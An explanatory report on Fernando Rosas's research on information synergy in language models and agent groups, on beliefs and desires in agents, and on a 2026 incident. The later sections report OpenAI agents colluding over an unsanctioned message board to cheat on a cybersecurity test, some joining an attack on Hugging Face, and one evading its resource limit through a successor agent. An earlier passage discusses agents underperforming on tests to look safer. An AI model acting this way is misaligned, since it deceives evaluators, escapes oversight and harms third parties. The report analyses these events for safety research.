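In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues looked for synergy inside language models. Rosas is the third of eight authors, none of whom lists PIBBSS as an affiliation. They mostly studied attention heads, the transformer components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. They recorded the strength of every head's output at each step while each model wrote 100-token answers to various prompts. They then estimated, for each pair of heads, the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one step to the next, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

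In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the most synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. The "experts" in DeepSeek V2 Lite, specialised subnetworks that the model switches between, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it. The researchers ranked heads within each model, so the pattern shows where synergy is relatively high but does not measure its absolute amount.

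Switching off attention heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order did. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen heads did.

These experiments show that the synergistic heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the comparison heads were either redundant heads, mostly from the early and late layers, or randomly selected. Damage to the middle layers might be worse for some reason other than synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

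Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. Training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the most redundant half when they used reinforcement learning. The choice of heads made no significant difference in supervised training, in which the model learns from worked answers. The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages general skills that depend on synergy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only one model, with five runs per condition.

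The analysis also reduces each head's output to a single number and examines heads only in pairs. Pairwise tests can miss synergy among larger groups. For example, any two private bits in the three-part system above give no information about the parity. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this and limit the study's claims to pairs. Researchers can analyse triplets, or use the practical test, which can detect synergy among any number of parts if redundancy doesn't hide it.

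### Groups of agents guessing numbers

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied similar measures to groups of AI agents. Riedl is the sole author and thanks Rosas for comments. In the main experiment, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all react the same way do badly at this game. If each responds to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot the target, and on the next round it can fall too far in the same way.

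Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation and personality. In the third, agents received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The practical test gave mixed evidence of emergence. About 3.5% of groups had a significant score individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Pooling the groups, however, gave a highly significant result, and after correction for bias the typical score was above zero in every condition. These results support a weak tendency toward emergence across many groups better than they support emergence in any particular group.

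The instruction to think about others changed how the groups coordinated. The guesses of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error only in that condition. The third agent added almost no information beyond that of the best pair, so Riedl attributes the change to alignment between pairs.

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl concludes that a good team needs both a common direction and members who contribute different things. In the game, for example, agents have to aim for the same total without all making the same adjustment. This result comes from a single task, and it is a correlation because Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the amounts of synergy. The evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance (p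 = 0.053).

Riedl also checked the results with minimum mutual information, and describes this check as conservative because the measure tends to overestimate redundancy. For the two-source decomposition, the opposite is true. Rearranging the three equations gives

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red

so any overestimate of redundancy increases the estimated synergy by the same amount. Riedl's main analysis used an older measure that never gives a higher redundancy than minimum mutual information, and is therefore the more cautious of the two.

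### Synergy and safety

Synergy describes how information is distributed among the parts of a system, regardless of the system's purpose, so a team of agents curing a disease and a team stealing money could have the same score. To learn about safety, researchers would have to measure an outcome that matters for safety, such as whether a group breaks into a computer system. The two experiments instead measured activity inside models and errors in a guessing game.

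If researchers did find synergy about a harmful outcome, auditors might have to analyse the agents' records together, because in the purest case any one agent's records would reveal nothing about what the group was going to do. Synergy might also make the group easier to stop. Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy is fragile because it can depend on every part, so removing one agent might be enough. A group with redundant members could carry on without one of them.

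Low synergy does not show that a group of agents is safe. Ten copies of a model that could each carry out the same attack would be highly redundant but very dangerous.

One of Riedl and Rosas's conjectures is that language models will tend to fail on questions that require combining several facts, even when people find those questions easy. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the answer also depends on the purpose of the trip, which requires bringing the car. They propose to score tasks by how much synergy the answer requires, and would count the conjecture as false if accuracy were unrelated to that score after controlling for human-rated difficulty. If the prediction held, developers could use it to identify likely failures before releasing a model.

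## Rosas's arguments about agency and the behaviour of AI agents

In talks and LessWrong posts, Rosas has discussed what makes something an agent and why an agent would help others at its own expense. He offers arguments and interpretations rather than new experiments. The experiments on groups of agents measured patterns in behaviour and did not address either question.

### Talks

Rosas's talk "Exploring the informational architecture of agency" was scheduled for 18 October 2024 at a workshop at the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics (BCAM) in Bilbao. BCAM's *Program* (2024) lists the talk in a session on goals and agency. According to BCAM (2024), the workshop was about how purposeless physical processes give rise to goal-directed behaviour.

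Rosas begins his abstract, in BCAM's *Invited speakers*, by saying that separating different types of information reveals an architecture "distinctive of the human brain". Localised processing ensures that inputs lead to the right outputs, while the associative cortices, which support complex thought, process information in a more distributed way. In their later study of attention heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Rosas, found a similar arrangement in language models, which counts against the claim if "distinctive" means unique.

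Rosas then turned to the perception-action loop, the cycle in which an agent observes the world, acts on it and observes the result. He proposed using computational mechanics to reverse-engineer such loops from data. This is harder than the problem in *AI in a vat*, where the designer knows how the world responds to every action. Data cover only the actions an agent took. If an agent in the two-state world never pushes, no amount of its data will show what a push does.

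According to the abstract, the paper also gives criteria for when researchers can model an agent using a "blanket", a boundary that carries every influence between the agent and its surroundings. For a robot, this might be its sensors and motors. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside should provide no further information about each other (I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0). If heat from the room also slows the robot's processor directly, the sensors and motors are not a complete blanket.

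Rosas gave a recorded talk for the Network Science Institute on 16 April 2025. In *The many faces of emergence*, Rosas (2025) accepted several definitions of emergence, as long as each leads to hypotheses that evidence could refute. He illustrated this with self-contained levels of description and synergy, and discussed applications to neuroscience and AI safety.

His link to Iliad, a conference on the theory of alignment, is less well documented. In June 2024, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann, 2024) listed him as a confirmed speaker for the first conference, due to begin in Berkeley on 28 August. The list is evidence that he planned to speak but doesn't confirm that he did.

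### Where beliefs and desires come from

Psychologists and economists often describe agents as systems driven by beliefs and desires. In his post "The separation principle: where do beliefs and desires come from?", Rosas argues that classic theorems from control theory and reinforcement learning can justify this description, so nobody has to assume it.

The theorems concern an agent that sees the world only partially. Its policy is a rule that maps each history of observations and actions to the next action. The best policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This problem is defined without beliefs, but under general conditions an optimal policy can first turn the history into a belief state and then choose an action from that state alone. No useful information is lost, because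 the belief state keeps everything in the history that helps to predict what will happen next.

A bet on the two-state world shows how the parts divide the work. The bet pays 1 if the world is in {A,B} and loses 3 if it is in C. If the agent's belief in {A,B} is b, the expected value of the bet is

b − 3(1 − b) = 4b − 3

so the agent should accept when b is above 3/4. At a belief of 1/2 the bet is worth −1, and the agent declines. After it waits and sees outcome 1, its belief rises to 9/11. The bet is now worth 3/11, and the agent accepts. If the loss were 6 instead of 3, the bet would be worth 7b − 6, or −3/11 at the same belief, and the agent would decline again. Its evidence and belief are the same in both cases, so only the choosing part has to change.

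A change in the world can affect only the first part. Suppose state C gave outcome 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. The same observation would then raise the agent's belief only to 0.6. The agent would decline the original bet, although its rule for choosing would still be to accept when its belief is above 3/4.

Rosas compares this to a result in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Under fairly mild conditions, one team of engineers can work on compressing messages and another on correcting errors, and their combined system will still be optimal, although most problems can't be divided this cleanly.

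An agent can treat its belief as a single best guess only in special cases. One is a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, where a controller can act as if its estimate of the state were true. In the bet, this would be a mistake. At a belief of 0.6, the best guess is {A,B}, and an agent that treated this guess as certain would accept a bet worth −0.6.

Actions also affect what an agent can learn. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 1/2 and can take one action before deciding whether to accept the original bet. If it waits, it has a 55% chance of seeing outcome 1, after which the bet is worth 3/11. If it doesn't see outcome 1, it declines the bet and gets nothing. Waiting is worth 0.55 × 3/11 = 0.15. Pushing is worth nothing, because it leaves the belief at 1/2 whatever the agent sees. The choosing part has to consider how each action will change the agent's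 beliefs as well as the world, which lets it value information without a separate desire for knowledge.

### Objections to the separation principle

The theorems describe one way to build an optimal agent. When a commenter asked whether beliefs were necessary, Rosas agreed that a policy can be implemented without computing them. A table listing the right action for every history would be enough, so optimal behaviour does not prove that an agent has beliefs.

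Rosas still expects to find something like them in capable agents, because deep learning tends to favour simple solutions and a division into two parts is much simpler than a giant table. He cites the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers as early support. However, those networks only predicted the next symbol in artificial sequences and did not pursue goals in a world that responded to them. Rosas writes that XOR Labs is now investigating how far the results apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning on control tasks, which would be a more direct test.

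Another commenter objected that holding beliefs about things that will never matter to one's goals wastes resources. Animals mostly keep track of food, mates and predators, and ignore the minerals in rocks. Rosas called this "absolutely right" and said that it would be more efficient to estimate only what is relevant to the task. This is a significant concession. If an agent's goals determine what it keeps track of, a designer cannot change only the goals, because the agent may lack beliefs that its new goals require. But what an agent keeps track of might then give an auditor clues about its goals.

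The principle also explains beliefs better than desires. The definition of the problem already includes the reward, so the theorems cannot explain where the reward comes from. Rosas acknowledges this, and says they may explain only why desires can be treated separately from beliefs.

### Describing abilities without rewards

Rewards are difficult to design, and Rosas says he is not a big fan of them. In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, he discusses the researcher Roy Fox's way of describing an agent's abilities without rewards. An agent's "capability space" C is the set of all probability distributions that the agent can bring about over the world's possible histories.

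Utilities then enter through the mathematics. Let u be any function that gives each history a score. The best average score the agent can achieve is

h(u) = max E_p[u], over all distributions p in C

Under Fox's assumptions, a standard mathematical tool called the Legendre–Fenchel transform recovers C from the values of h(u) for every u. For example, suppose a robot can leave a door open with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. If an open door scores 1 and a closed door scores 0, the robot's best average score is 0.7. If the scores are swapped, its best average is 0.8. These two averages are enough to recover the range, because the highest probability of an open door is 0.7 and the lowest is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

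One assumption is that C is convex, meaning that an agent able to produce two distributions can also produce any mixture of them. Rosas agreed with a commenter that this is "not trivial at all". If the robot could produce only exactly 0.2 or 0.7, and had no way to choose between them at random, it would get the same two scores as before. The tests would wrongly suggest that it could also produce 0.5.

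This is attractive for safety because a claim such as "the agent cannot bring about this outcome" becomes a claim about the shape of C. Each test rules out some distributions, so a finite number of tests puts an outer limit on what the agent can do. But this works only if each test measures the agent's best possible performance. If the agent does worse than it could, either on purpose or because the testers did not know how to get its best performance, the limit will be too tight and the agent will look safer than it is.

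### The Hugging Face incident

Rosas notes that the division into beliefs and desires can fail when several agents interact. His post "On the origins of altruistic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident" concerns a very large case. From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR (2026) and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, describes the attack as an offshoot of the cheating.

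What puzzled many observers was that some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to get information for the others. Rosas writes that they did so "without having a clear reason", and looks for explanations in evolutionary biology and economics. In the comments he discusses two of his numbered hypotheses:

- **H2** concerns misgeneralisation, in which an agent carries over behaviour from training to a situation where it no longer serves the original purpose.
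- **H4** is that the agent puts the group's success at the task ahead of its own score.

Several commenters offered explanations that Rosas regarded as forms of H2. He accepted that "proper generalisation" might be a better name for it if reward is not what a trained agent aims at. Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores, without necessarily making the agent want high scores. If cooperation worked in training, an agent that cooperates at its own expense is correctly applying what it learned. Rosas also agreed that he should have listed one commenter's reinterpretation of H2 as a separate variant, and said that the puzzlement at the start of his post was partly rhetorical.

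H2 and H4 are compatible, because H2 is about how the behaviour arose and H4 is about what the agents were trying to achieve. Training could have given the agents a concern for the group that carried over to the test.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

One proposal on LessWrong is that OpenAI trained the agents in teams whose members shared a reward. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing its own task, and can give this up to raise the chances of four others from 20% to 50% each. The agent loses 0.2 expected passes and the others gain 1.2 in total. An agent trained to maximise only its own score would refuse, while one trained to maximise the team's total would accept. OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together, and that it believes this led some agents without collaboration tools to find other ways to collaborate. This is good evidence that cooperation carried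 over from training, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared rewards.

Another possibility is that the agents were following instructions. An agent trained to assist other agents may learn to do what it is told without working out who benefits, much as ants follow chemical trails. If so, an agent would be more likely to sacrifice itself when another agent told it to, whether or not the group stood to gain much.

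The agents might also have expected favours in return. This fits poorly with Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which reports that agents recruited others that were near the end of their runs. Those volunteers had little time left to be repaid. Ajeya Cotra of METR has also said that some agents helped after they had solved their own tasks legitimately, when they no longer needed help.

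The agents may have given up less than their sacrifices suggest. According to Axios, agents also recruited those that had seen forbidden answers, and treated them as "poisoned". One agent reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the example above, an agent would accept only if it valued another's pass at more than one-sixth of its own (0.2/1.2). If it had no chance of passing, any concern for the others would be enough. Sacrifices by agents with nothing to lose are therefore weak evidence of strong altruism, although those agents would still need some reason to help.

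Rosas wrote that the post was partly meant to encourage further analyses that could confirm or reject the hypotheses. Researchers could start with the existing transcripts, comparing agents that still had a real chance of passing with agents that did not, and checking whether sacrifices followed direct requests or the agents' own estimates of the benefit to the group. A synergy score would not help much, because it measures coordination, not motives. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not reflect what caused their decisions.

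The role of training is harder to establish from transcripts. The clearest test would be to train copies of one model with individual rewards, shared rewards, or rewards for following another agent's instructions, and then give them all a task with individual scores. If only the copies trained with shared rewards sacrificed their own scores, this would support the team-training explanation. If all three groups did so equally often, a more general tendency to cooperate would be more likely. OpenAI is in the best position to run this experiment because it knows how it trained the original agents.

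The incident also bears on *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper that Rosas co-wrote with Hyland, Jarne Ornia and others, which argues that developers should build capable systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities and resources. The agents on the message board also had limited resources, but Axios reports that the one that created the board got round its limit by passing its work to a successor with a fresh budget. Hyland and colleagues want developers to combine agents "legibly", which a secret message board does not allow, so the incident does not refute their proposal. But it means that limits on each agent are not enough unless developers also control how the agents communicate and what they can hand on to each other.
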